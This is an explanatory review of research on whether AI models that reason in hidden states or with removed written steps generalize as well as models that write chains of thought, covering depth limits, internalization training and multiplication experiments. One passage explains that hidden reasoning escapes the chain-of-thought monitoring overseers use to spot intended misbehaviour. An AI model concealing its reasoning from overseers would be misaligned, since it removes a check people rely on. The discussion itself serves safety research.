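# Whether internalized and latent reasoning generalize as well as explicit scratchpads

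## Written steps, hidden steps and three tests of generalization

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a multi-step problem immediately, or it can first write out intermediate results and read them back. Researchers call these written results a scratchpad or a chain of thought, and both are explicit steps. Explicit steps make models considerably more accurate at arithmetic and symbolic reasoning, but they take time to generate. Since 2023, several groups have therefore trained models to work through the steps internally and write only the answer. On problems that resemble the training data, some of these models come close to models that write out their steps. It is less settled whether they also succeed on new combinations of known facts, longer chains of reasoning and problems from other sources.

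### How a transformer reaches an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text, using the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. The model then converts the top layer's vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

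Designers fix a model's number of layers in advance. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers whether the question is ten words long or a thousand. A longer question gives the model more positions to compute at in parallel, but no more layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limit in *Ceiling of a Task*. They gave small transformers a row of elements to multiply in order, so that each product depended on the one before. Without written steps, a two-layer model could keep track of about 8 elements, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. Models that wrote down every running product solved all the lengths in the experiment, up to 128.

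Writing out steps helps because each written token re-enters the model at the first layer and gets a full pass. A model that writes a hundred tokens has made a hundred passes, each of which can build on the last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written steps as working memory and points out that they are the only way information in a transformer can get from a later layer back to an earlier one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve. Without the steps, it can solve only a much narrower class of problems that can be solved in parallel.

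### One question under five regimes

Suppose a model has learned two atomic facts, or single stored relations: "Alice's son is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Carol". A user asks for the wife of Alice's son. Neither fact is in the prompt, so the model has to recall both from its weights. The question takes two hops, and the bridge entity that links them is Bob, whom the question never names.

A model trained only on questions and answers must answer directly, so it has one forward pass to get to Carol. It may have memorized the answer to the whole question, in which case Bob plays no part. Or it may combine the two facts internally. Combining stored facts or rules without writing intermediate results is called implicit reasoning. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about an invented world and found that, after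 very long training, it reasoned this way. The lower layers retrieved the first fact, a vector at layer 5 represented the bridge entity, and the upper layers used that vector to retrieve the second fact. Only the upper layers remain once the model has identified Bob, so they need their own copy of the fact about Bob's wife.

With explicit steps, the model writes "Alice's son is Bob", takes "Bob" back in as input at the first layer, and then completes "Bob's wife is" as it would if that were the whole prompt. Each lookup runs through all the layers and is a task the model could already do.

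In use, a model with internalized steps looks the same as the direct-answer model, taking in the question and outputting "Carol" after one pass, but it was trained differently. It first learned to write "Alice's son is Bob" before answering, and its trainers then gradually removed the written steps until only the answer was left. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this procedure. It calls the result implicit chain of thought and reserves "No CoT" for models that never saw any steps.

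Latent reasoning adds computation between question and answer, but keeps it in hidden vectors that the model never turns into words. One version uses continuous thoughts. Normally the model converts its final vector into a word and takes that word as its next input. In Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the model takes the vector itself as its next input. It learns to do this through training that replaces written steps with vectors in stages. For the question about Alice, the first pass might end in a vector that encodes Bob, or Bob along with some other candidates, and the next pass starts from that vector at the first layer. A continuous thought therefore gives the model another pass through its layers, as a written word does. However, Hao and colleagues mostly used a constant number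 of thoughts, and He and colleagues show that with any constant number of latent steps, a transformer's depth stays bounded however long the problem is.

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, gets the extra depth by sending its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) used a stack of four layers and ran it up to eight times in training. The layers can find Bob on the first loop. On a later loop, the same layers apply the same stored facts to a vector that now contains Bob, so a single copy of "Bob's wife is Carol" should be enough.

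Pause tokens, which are easy to confuse with these methods, are contentless tokens that give the model extra positions for computation before it answers. Because designers choose them in advance, they carry no intermediate result from one pass to the next. They allow more computation in parallel but no additional sequential steps, and He and colleagues conclude that they can replace written steps only where the work can run in parallel.

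### The two jobs of explicit steps

Deng and colleagues observe that explicit steps serve two separate purposes. During training, they are supervision that shows the model how to get from question to answer. Given only the answer, the model would have to work out the method itself. At inference, when the trained model is in use, the steps are a scratchpad for intermediate results. For example, a model that multiplies 12 by 34 with explicit steps writes 48 and 360 before it writes 408. Seeing these partial products in training helps it learn long multiplication, and writing them down at inference helps it add them up.

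The internalized model is trained on written steps but answers without a scratchpad, so comparing it with a model trained only on answers shows how much the supervision helps. When Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on multiplication with answers only, it solved 29% of four-digit by four-digit problems and none of the nine-digit by nine-digit ones. When they trained it on written steps and then removed the steps, it solved 99% of the nine-digit problems. Both models answer in one pass through the same 12 layers, so the difference must come from training.

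Deng and colleagues argue that once a model has learned from written steps, its hidden states can take over from the scratchpad, and they make a good case for this in nine-digit multiplication. But their test problems had the same number of digits as the training problems, and they say the method's full generalization is still under investigation. An internalized model also answers in a single pass, so it has the same depth limit as a model that never saw a written step. No training can remove that limit, so the model must fail on a task whose steps truly depend on one another once the chain is long enough.

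The question about Alice is well within that limit, since 12 layers are ample for two lookups. If a model fails on it, a more likely reason is that the layers after the point where it identifies Bob do not store the fact about Bob's wife. Hidden reasoning can therefore fail because the model has too few layers or because it cannot access a fact it knows when it needs it, and these two failures require different tests.

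### Three tests and a weaker one

Kohli and colleagues give exact definitions for chained facts. They divide all atomic facts into two groups, C_ID and C_OOD. The training data contain every fact on its own, plus questions that chain together up to k_train facts, all from C_ID. Three tests follow from this setup.

An in-distribution test uses unseen questions built from C_ID. For example, "the wife of Alice's son" is not in the training data, but both facts needed to answer it appear there in other combinations. The training data may include "the employer of Alice's son", which uses the first fact, and "the wife of Dan's brother" (Dan's brother is Bob), which uses the second.

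Systematic generalization is success on questions built from C_OOD. For example, the training data states that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol, but no training question combines either fact with another. The model has learned to combine facts about other families and must apply the same rule to this one. Kohli and colleagues compare these facts to obscure ones in ordinary training text, which may appear as plain statements but never be used to answer a question. This is perhaps the most informative of the tests in practice, because nobody can list in advance every combination users will ask about.

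Depth extrapolation means solving chains with more steps than any chain in training. If the training questions stopped at two hops, a suitable test would be "the employer of the mother of the wife of Alice's son". The facts come from C_ID, so the model has combined them before and only the length is new.

Much of the literature on hidden reasoning, however, concerns school mathematics, where no one has a list of atomic facts to divide. Researchers usually train on one collection of problems and test on another of the same general kind. This is a test of dataset shift, and it is weaker because several things change at once, all uncontrolled. The new problems may have longer solutions, larger numbers or merely different phrasing, and some may be near copies of training problems. It is therefore hard to tell why accuracy drops, and steady accuracy does not show that the model can combine what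 it has only learned separately.

The length of training complicates all of these results. In grokking, a model generalizes only after training far past the point where it fits its training data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model got over 99% of its training questions right after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on the in-distribution test had never exceeded 9.2%. Stopping there would have suggested that the model could only memorize. With around 50 times as much training, its accuracy on the same test became almost perfect.

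They explain this as a competition between two solutions inside the model. The model can quickly memorize every combined question, but this takes up a lot of storage because each question needs its own entry. Learning to combine facts is slower but needs at most two copies of each atomic fact. Training steadily favours solutions that take up less storage, which in the long run means combining. Consistent with this explanation, the delay shrank when the researchers supplied more combined questions per atomic fact, and nearly vanished at a ratio of 18 to one. A failed test is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how long the model trained and on what mixture of data.

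A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives right answers in training without the intended computation. For example, if the answer to most training questions about Alice's family is "Carol", a model can do well on them by always saying "Carol". There are three separate claims here: that the model is accurate on familiar combinations, that it is accurate on unfamiliar ones, and that its hidden computation passes through Bob. Evidence for one is often presented as if it established the others.

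### Why hide the steps, and what people lose

The most obvious reason to hide the steps is speed. For nine-digit multiplication, the written steps take 246 tokens. Deng and colleagues' internalized model skips those tokens and was 11 times faster than the model that wrote them. Continuous thoughts and loops save less per step because each step still requires a pass through the layers, so any gain has to come from needing fewer steps.

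The other reason is that hidden steps don't have to be put into words. Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a written chain serve only to make the text fluent, while a few require real planning, and that the model spends almost the same computation on each. A written word also commits the model to one continuation, whereas a vector can keep several possible next steps open. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), adds that a model may lose fine detail whenever it has to express its internal state as a word from a fixed vocabulary. These are reasons to expect that hidden steps could work well, but they are not direct evidence about whether a model that reasons this way will cope with unfamiliar problems.

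When reasoning steps are hidden, people can't read them. Korbak and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, research institutes and universities, consider written steps a valuable but imperfect safety measure because an overseer can search them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that latent reasoning models might not need to write out any of their reasoning.

The hidden methods differ in how much they conceal. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and a text of T tokens, this depth grows as L(log T + log D). A run of continuous thoughts that nobody can interpret multiplies it by the number of thoughts.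 An internalized model hides steps that used to be visible, but it still answers in one ordinary pass, so its opaque serial depth does not increase.

Models are getting better at answering without written steps, even when they aren't specially trained to do so. Pachocki et al. (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture.

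### Three positions

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) develop the written-steps view in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They argue that a model can handle a new composite task because writing turns it into familiar single steps, which the model applies in turn. Deng and colleagues take the internalization view that a model that has learned from written steps can afterwards keep the intermediate results in its hidden states. Hao and colleagues take the continuous-thought view that a model benefits from feeding intermediate results back into itself, but that those results need not be words.

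All three views allow for a correct answer about Alice's daughter-in-law when the model has seen both facts in other combinations. They differ when it has seen each fact only on its own. A model that writes "Bob" recreates exactly the situation in which it learned who Bob's wife is. An internalized model has to retrieve that fact in the layers that remain after identifying Bob. A model with continuous thoughts returns to the first layer, but with a vector it produced in place of the word "Bob", and that vector may or may not retrieve the stored fact.

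## The case for written steps: each step reuses an operation already learned

A problem as a whole can be unlike anything in the training data even if every written step in it is routine. For example, naming Bob's wife is routine once the model has written "Bob". Liang and colleagues formalize this observation in a theorem that bounds the error on such problems.

### A bound on the error of the whole chain

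One formal setup treats the text in front of the model as a state. At each step the model reads the state and adds k new tokens to it, and the oldest k tokens drop out so that the length stays the same. After T steps, the newest tokens are the answer. The training data contain only single steps, each a state paired with the correct next tokens, with no complete chains for the target problem and no questions paired with final answers. For example, a model might have learned to translate English into French and French into German, and now has to translate English into German. Doing this directly would require a mapping the model was never trained on. With written steps, it writes the French and then translates that into German.

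The theorem concerns risk, which is the model's average loss on new examples. The loss is small when the model gives the correct token a high probability. Liang and colleagues prove that

risk on the whole problem ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (risk of step 1 + risk of step 2 + … + risk of step T)

where B is the largest loss a single token can incur. The factor in front does not depend on T, so a longer chain raises the limit only by adding terms to the sum.

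The proof follows the chain up to its first mistake. The model always writes its most probable token, so its text matches the correct text until then. The chance that the first mistake comes at step 7, for example, therefore can't exceed the model's error rate on step 7 when the earlier steps are correct. Adding these error rates over all the steps gives an upper limit on the chance of any mistake. A model that picks the wrong token must have given the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least log 2 on that token, or (log 2)/k averaged over the step. The proof uses this to convert error rates into losses, and it assigns the maximum loss B to everything after the first mistake.

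Tokens are discrete, which matters here because a model that is 70% sure of "Bob" and one that is 99% sure both write "Bob", and the next step receives the same input. A hidden vector instead carries its inaccuracies forward, so extending the proof to continuous thoughts would also require showing that small errors in the vector stay small.

The second result is about training data. Suppose a model trains on n examples of each step. It will do somewhat worse on new examples, and for a single step this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the model learned T steps separately, the gaps could add up to T/√n. But a model that writes its steps uses the same weights for all of them, so it learns one predictor from all nT examples, and chance deviations in different steps partly cancel. For a model class of fixed capacity, the total gap is then of order √(T/n). For 100 steps, that is 10/√n instead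 of 100/√n. This reduction assumes that n stays the same as chains get longer. If a fixed total number of examples has to cover more steps, the gap again grows in proportion to T.

When an ordinary transformer combines facts internally, it looks up each fact in different layers, so the lookups do not share weights as written steps do. A looped transformer shares weights across steps without writing them out.

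### Atom-Task

Liang and colleagues tested the theory on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs (α with β, γ with δ, ε with ω), doubling every letter, removing consecutive repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. Given αγ and the list "double, reverse, swap", a model that writes its steps produces ααγγ, then γγαα, then δδββ.

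They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on three training sets of about 5,000 steps each. The first set contained single steps, the second contained three-step chains, and the third mixed three-step chains with five-step chains that used at most two different operations. For each set, they trained one model to write the string after every operation and another to write only the final string. The table shows the models' accuracy on 500 new problems of each length, averaged over three training runs.

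| Training data | Writes steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Single steps | No | 11% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Three-step chains | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three-step chains | No | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| Three- and five-step chains | Yes | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Three- and five-step chains | No | 51% | 27% | 12% | 6% |

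After training on three-step chains, the model that wrote its steps solved 79% of the nine-step problems, against 5% for the model that did not. The theorem, however, is about models trained only on single steps, and for those, accuracy with written steps fell to 22% at nine steps. This is probably because single-step examples never show a state with other operations still to be done, so the states partway through a long chain differed from those in training. Liang and colleagues have a version of the theorem for this case, which adds a penalty for each step whose states differ between training and test, and these penalties add up along the chain. Whether the steps resemble those in training therefore has to be checked for each new problem, but including short chains in the training data seems to help a great deal.

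In another experiment, they removed one operation from all the multi-step training chains, so the model saw it only on its own. This is close to a test of systematic generalization, although the other operations had appeared in combinations. Models that wrote their steps solved between 67% and 87% of the nine-step problems, depending on which operation was removed. When it was reversal, models solved 87% with written steps and 6% without.

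This evidence doesn't show that a model has to write out the steps when it is in use. In Atom-Task, the models that wrote only answers had also never seen steps in training, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training on steps from that of writing them. Deng and colleagues' result on nine-digit multiplication suggests that training on steps can sometimes be enough.

Liang and colleagues found a similar contrast on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After training on 30,000 problems from a related collection, MetaMathQA, Llama2-7B solved 39% with steps and 8% without, and Qwen2.5-3B solved 79% and 19%. When they chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, accuracy with steps changed by less than three percentage points. They describe this as a shift within one family of problems, so it is weak evidence about new combinations.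 The answer-only figures are also hard to interpret, because Qwen2.5-3B solved 64% before this training. Training on answers alone made it much worse, probably because it stopped the model from writing steps it could already write.

### Combining what the model learned separately

A stricter test uses facts that the model never saw combined with others in training. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) built an invented world of 2,000 entities and kept 5% of its facts out of every combined question in training. An eight-layer transformer trained on answers alone eventually passed the in-distribution test but could not combine the held-back facts, even after millions of training steps. The same kind of model, trained to write the bridge entity before the answer, became almost perfect on the in-distribution test within about 4,000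 steps and went on to combine the held-back facts as well. Even a two-layer model trained this way reached 99.4% on those facts. Because the facts were the same in both conditions, this is very clean evidence that writing the bridge helps systematic generalization, at least for two hops.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, varied how many of the steps a model sees in training. In one task, they trained small transformers to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in lists of 4 and 16 numbers, then tested them on lists of 10. Models trained on answers only scored 97% on the training lengths and 14% on the new one. Models trained on full written steps scored 99.5% and 75%, even though their intermediate results were also checked. More data did not close the gap. After 10 million examples, answer-only models reached only about 30% on the new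 lengths, both on this task and on a path-counting task. Accuracy on new lengths was also lower when the training chains kept only 30% or 50% of their steps than when they kept all of them.

Since 10 lies between 4 and 16, this is not depth extrapolation. The answer-only models' failure is perhaps more surprising because they had seen both shorter and longer lists. They had apparently learned something specific to each training length, as one would expect of a shortcut.

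### What each step has to contain

The argument for written steps assumes that the model can work out the next step from the current state. In Atom-Task, each written step normally repeats the current string and the operations still to come. When Liang and colleagues removed this bookkeeping, average accuracy fell only slightly on three-step and five-step problems, but from 85% to 68% on seven-step problems. The original list of operations was still in the question, but the model would have had to work out how far down the list it had got, which gets harder as the chain gets longer.

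Wang, Huang and colleagues found a larger effect in a task where the model recovers a set of equations from examples and then uses them. Accuracy on unfamiliar problem sizes was 95% when each step restated the conditions it depended on, and 13% when it did not. Without the restatement, accuracy on the training problems also fell, from 97% to 44%, so the restatement helped the model learn the task as well as generalize.

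This may explain why Yao and colleagues' model, trained to write out two-hop chains, could not solve three-hop questions. It succeeded when the researchers split each question by hand into two overlapping two-hop questions, and accuracy exceeded 90% once they added three-hop examples to the training data. Every lookup was familiar, but the model had learned to do two and stop. Atom-Task models went from three steps to nine, and one difference is that their written steps listed the remaining operations, so each step left a shorter problem of the same form. Yao and colleagues' chains contained only the entities, so the model had to infer from its position in the chain which relation came next. The experiments also differ in other ways, since Qwen3-4B had extensive earlier training and the small transformer had none.

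Knowing how to carry out a step is also different from knowing which step comes next. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers on fragments of longer chains. A full chain might run from A to B to C, where B is always 1 more than A and C is 2 more than B, but the training text showed only pieces such as A and B, mixed with irrelevant letters. At test time the model had to produce the whole chain. When given a correct partial chain, it calculated the next value almost perfectly, but without worked examples in the prompt, it almost never put the letters in the right order. When the prompt included examples that showed the order, a three-layer model that had seen fragments of up to three letters got 99.6% of five-letter chains entirely right. Even with these examples, the training fragments had to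 be at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain.

The steps in the training data also have to be mostly correct, though how correct depends on the task. When Yao and colleagues replaced 5% of the bridge entities in their two-hop training examples with wrong ones, accuracy on the held-back facts fell from 99.4% to 51.3%. Corrupting the final answers at the same rate had little effect. They traced one error to a corrupted example. The model had learned a wrong bridge from one question and reused it in another that began with the same entity and relation, which shows that a shared predictor can spread mistakes as well as skills. But Liang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the steps in Atom-Task's training chains without lowering accuracy, possibly because Atom-Task has only five rules, each with many correct examples to outweigh the bad ones, while a single fact about an invented world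 has few.

### How errors build up over a long chain

Even when every step is familiar, a longer chain gives the model more chances to make an error. Suppose each step is correct with probability p, errors are independent, and the model never corrects one. A chain of t steps then succeeds with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, that is about 90% over 10 steps and 61% over 50. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the chain length at which the success rate drops to one half. This length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When accuracy per step is already high, a small improvement can therefore make the model reliable over much longer chains.

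Real errors do not follow this formula closely. In Atom-Task, the model trained on three-step chains solved 99.3% of three-step problems. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would have solved about 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved 79%. Individual steps must have been less reliable in longer chains, which again suggests that the states in those chains were less familiar.

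A model's own mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of this group, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with over 200 billion parameters. *LEAD*, a 2026 paper on long reasoning tasks, likewise reports that larger models are more accurate on each step but still accumulate errors.

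The theorem does not rule out this kind of drift. It treats the chain as failed from the first mistake onward, so it does not describe how a model behaves when it reads its own wrong text, a limit Liang and colleagues acknowledge. They also restrict the theory to models that learn by imitating correct steps, whereas developers train many current reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful chains. The training method may matter. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of Qwen3 that reinforcement learning had trained to reason in writing before each answer, errors in the history no longer lowered accuracy, possibly because these models worked out each turn afresh without referring back to their earlier answers.

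Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of 2025, could add no more than six. GPT-5, which reasoned in writing, could add 2,176. However, addition can in principle run in parallel, so the number of layers may not have limited the models that answered directly. The researchers note that further training on the task might change the result.

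### Room for intermediate results

Written steps may also give a model more memory. The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist makes this argument in a reply to Arike (2025), *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*. Suppose a model must calculate N separate results and then compare them all, where N has no fixed limit. A written chain can grow with N, but a hidden state of fixed size has to hold all N results at once and will run out of room when N is large enough. A transformer also stores vectors from every layer for each token it writes and can look them up later, so the written chain holds more information than its words alone. The commenter calls the argument "hand-wavey" and is not very confident in it.

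It also applies to some hidden methods more than others. A looped transformer keeps a separate vector for every token in the question, so its memory grows with the length of the question but not with the number of intermediate results. A model with continuous thoughts gains a new position with each thought, so it could in principle make more room by producing more thoughts.

A growing text also has limits as memory. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) points out that the model still has to read the whole text and choose the next token in a constant number of sequential operations. That is enough to pick the largest of a thousand written numbers, since the comparisons can run in parallel. If the result depends on processing the thousand entries in order, the model also has to write down running results.

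Written steps may be less efficient than latent reasoning when work can run in parallel, because they have to come one after another. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) supports this with a theoretical analysis. In a search problem, for example, if the training chains show only the path that led to the solution, the model has to pick the successful branch at the first written step, even though the current state doesn't show which one that is. It could instead learn to write out the whole search, but the chain would be much longer, with many more chances for error.

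## Training the steps in and then removing them

If written steps mainly help a model to learn, a trained model should be able to work without them. Researchers can test this by training a model with written steps and then removing them. Yuntian Deng and co-workers developed two ways to do this. The first copies hidden states from a model that writes its steps, and the second deletes the steps from the training text a few tokens at a time.

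### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, started with a teacher model trained to write out its steps. As the teacher writes, it produces a grid of hidden vectors, with a row for each layer and a column for each written token. The researchers took one vector per layer along the diagonal, from the bottom layer at the first token to the top layer at the last. They trained a student model to answer with these vectors in place of some of its own, and an emulator model to predict the vectors from the question alone. Finally, they connected the emulator to the student and trained them together on questions and answers.

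GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, solved 97% of four-digit by four-digit multiplications with this method but only 10% of five-digit ones. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, solved 96% of the five-digit problems. The researchers suggested that a model might need enough layers for all the intermediate calculations.

The final round of training also changed what the hidden vectors contained, and they became more useful once they no longer had to match the written steps. Before this round, when the researchers turned the emulator's predictions on GSM8K back into words, the words resembled the teacher's written steps, and GPT-2 Medium got 9.4% of validation problems right. Afterwards the words no longer made sense, but accuracy had risen to 21.9%. When the researchers froze the emulator, so that it kept imitating the teacher, accuracy reached only 13.0%.

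### Deleting the steps from the training text

Deng and colleagues then found a simpler method that needs only one model, which they call stepwise internalization. Let x be the question, z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the written steps, and y the answer. The model first learns to write everything, by minimizing

−log P(y, z₁, …, zₘ | x)

After t updates to the weights, the first s(t) tokens of the steps are gone from the training text, and the loss becomes

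−log P(y, z₍ₛ₍ₜ₎₊₁₎, …, zₘ | x)

The model no longer has to write the deleted tokens, but the rest of the chain and the answer still depend on them. The schedule is linear:

s(t) = ⌊Δt/T⌋

where T is the number of updates in an epoch (one pass through the training data) and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per epoch. Deng and colleagues used Δ = 8 for multiplication. With 808,000 training problems in batches of 32, this deletes one token about every 3,200 updates, and the 246 tokens of a nine-digit problem are gone after about 31 epochs.

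The table shows the stages for 12 × 34. Numbers are written backwards, so the question is 2 1 × 4 3, the partial products 48 and 360 become 8 4 and 0 6 3, and the answer 408 becomes 8 0 4. Writing the units first makes the digits easier to predict, since carries move from the units upward.

| Stage | Steps in the training text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
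| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model no longer writes the 8 in 48 but still needs it for the answer, so it has to compute that digit internally. By stage 3, it writes none of 48 but still writes 360 before adding. At stage 6, it has to find both products, add them and carry the 1 from 4 + 6 while writing only the answer.

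The model still makes more than one pass, because it writes the answer one digit at a time and can use the vectors it computed for earlier digits. A nine-digit problem takes up to 18 passes, compared with more than 250 for a model that also writes the steps.

Two further measures keep training stable. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, scales its updates using a running record of recent gradients. Deleting a token changes the loss abruptly and makes this record misleading, so Deng and colleagues clear it after each deletion. They also use removal smoothing, which deletes s(t) + o tokens instead of s(t), where o is a random whole number with probability proportional to e^(−4o). About 98% of the time o is zero, and the rest of the time the model practices a later stage early.

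### What the method achieved, and how easily it failed

GPT-2 Small reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit multiplication after it was trained with written steps that were then removed. It scored 100% when it wrote out the steps and zero when it was trained only on answers. On five-digit problems, it reached 95% with the steps removed, while distillation reached 10% with the same 12 layers. A lack of layers therefore does not explain the distilled model's lower accuracy.

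By the time Deng and colleagues had removed all the steps, accuracy on eleven-digit problems was zero. When they removed only some of the steps, the model solved more than 70% of the problems and ran four times as fast as one that wrote every step. A version that laid out the written steps as a binary tree also succeeded at nine digits and failed at eleven.

On GSM8K, removing the steps cost more accuracy:

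| Training | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Phi-3 3.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 13% | 17% | 28% | 38% |
| Distilled hidden states | 20% | 22% | – | – |
| Steps removed in stages | 30% | 35% | 31% | 51% |
| Steps written out | 41% | 44% | 74% | 68% |

Mistral 7B's 51% was a strong result in 2024, when GPT-4 scored 44% without written steps. But it was only 13 percentage points above answer-only training, while using written steps raised accuracy by 30 points. For Phi-3, the corresponding gains were 3 and 46 points. Word problems may be harder to internalize than nine-digit multiplication because each one needs its own plan, while every multiplication follows the same procedure. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) similarly reports that models learned to reason without written steps when the training problems followed a fixed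 pattern, but overfitted when the pattern varied.

The method is also fragile. In tests on seven-digit multiplication, even the full version's accuracy briefly dropped to zero before recovering. Without removal smoothing, accuracy collapsed after about 50 tokens were removed and did not recover. Without the optimizer resets, it collapsed permanently after about 100. Removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 also prevented the model from learning the task. In a separate test on nine-digit problems, only one of two runs with different random seeds but otherwise identical settings solved the task, so the 99% figure comes from a successful run.

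Deleting steps from the right end of the chain also did much worse than deleting them from the left. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the work of the early steps across all the positions of the question, but has only a few positions left for the late ones. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, found the same effect in a simpler task, where a model adds a list of numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by n. Deleting from the left worked in about a third of runs, and deleting from the right never did. They offer a different explanation, based on where in the text the model has to make up for the deleted steps. With deletion from the left, that position is always just after the question, even as more steps are deleted, whereas with deletion from the right it changes at every stage.

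### Inside an internalized multiplier

These results don't explain why training on answers alone fails so badly when the same network can do the task. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest model they could get to learn four-digit multiplication through stepwise internalization. It had two layers and four attention heads, the components that fetch information from other positions in the text. Trained from scratch on 80,800 problems, it solved every test problem after the steps were removed. When trained on answers alone, the same network solved about 1%, as did a larger one with 12 layers and eight heads.

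Each digit of a product comes from a column of smaller products. Let a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, … be the digits of the two factors, starting from the units. To get digit k of the answer, one adds every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k to the carry from the column before, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries the rest. For 12 × 34, column 0 is 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. Column 2 is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. In longer products, the middle digits depend on nearly every digit of both factors.

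The internalized model splits this work between its layers. At each position in the first layer, a head attends mainly to one pair of digits, and the vector there stores information about their product. To produce an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products needed for it. For the third digit from the right, these include a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. Bai and colleagues could also use a linear formula to estimate each column's total much more accurately from this model's hidden vectors than from those of the answer-only model.

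The written steps in the training text multiply the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and keep a running sum, as in 12 × 4 and then 12 × 30. The hidden computation seems to collect digit products by column instead. This account is partial because the evidence is mainly attention patterns and what can be read from the vectors, but it suggests that a model can learn from written steps without reproducing them internally.

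Tsilivis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the shape of the network. With the total number of parameters held roughly constant, 25-layer models did poorly on a 25-step problem, and wide four-layer models did better. Even one-layer models sometimes succeeded on the easier versions of the task. If each written step moved into its own layer, the 25-layer models should have been well suited to the problem. The models apparently did much of the work in parallel instead.

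The model trained to multiply from answers alone, by contrast, quickly learned the two lowest digits of the product and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between. It got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled into a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights cannot improve.

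To test this diagnosis, they added a second training objective that required two heads in the network's second layer to predict each column's total. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. It had therefore been capable of multiplication, but the earlier training had not found the right weights. However, column totals are intermediate results, so the network was still being taught the steps, though not as text.

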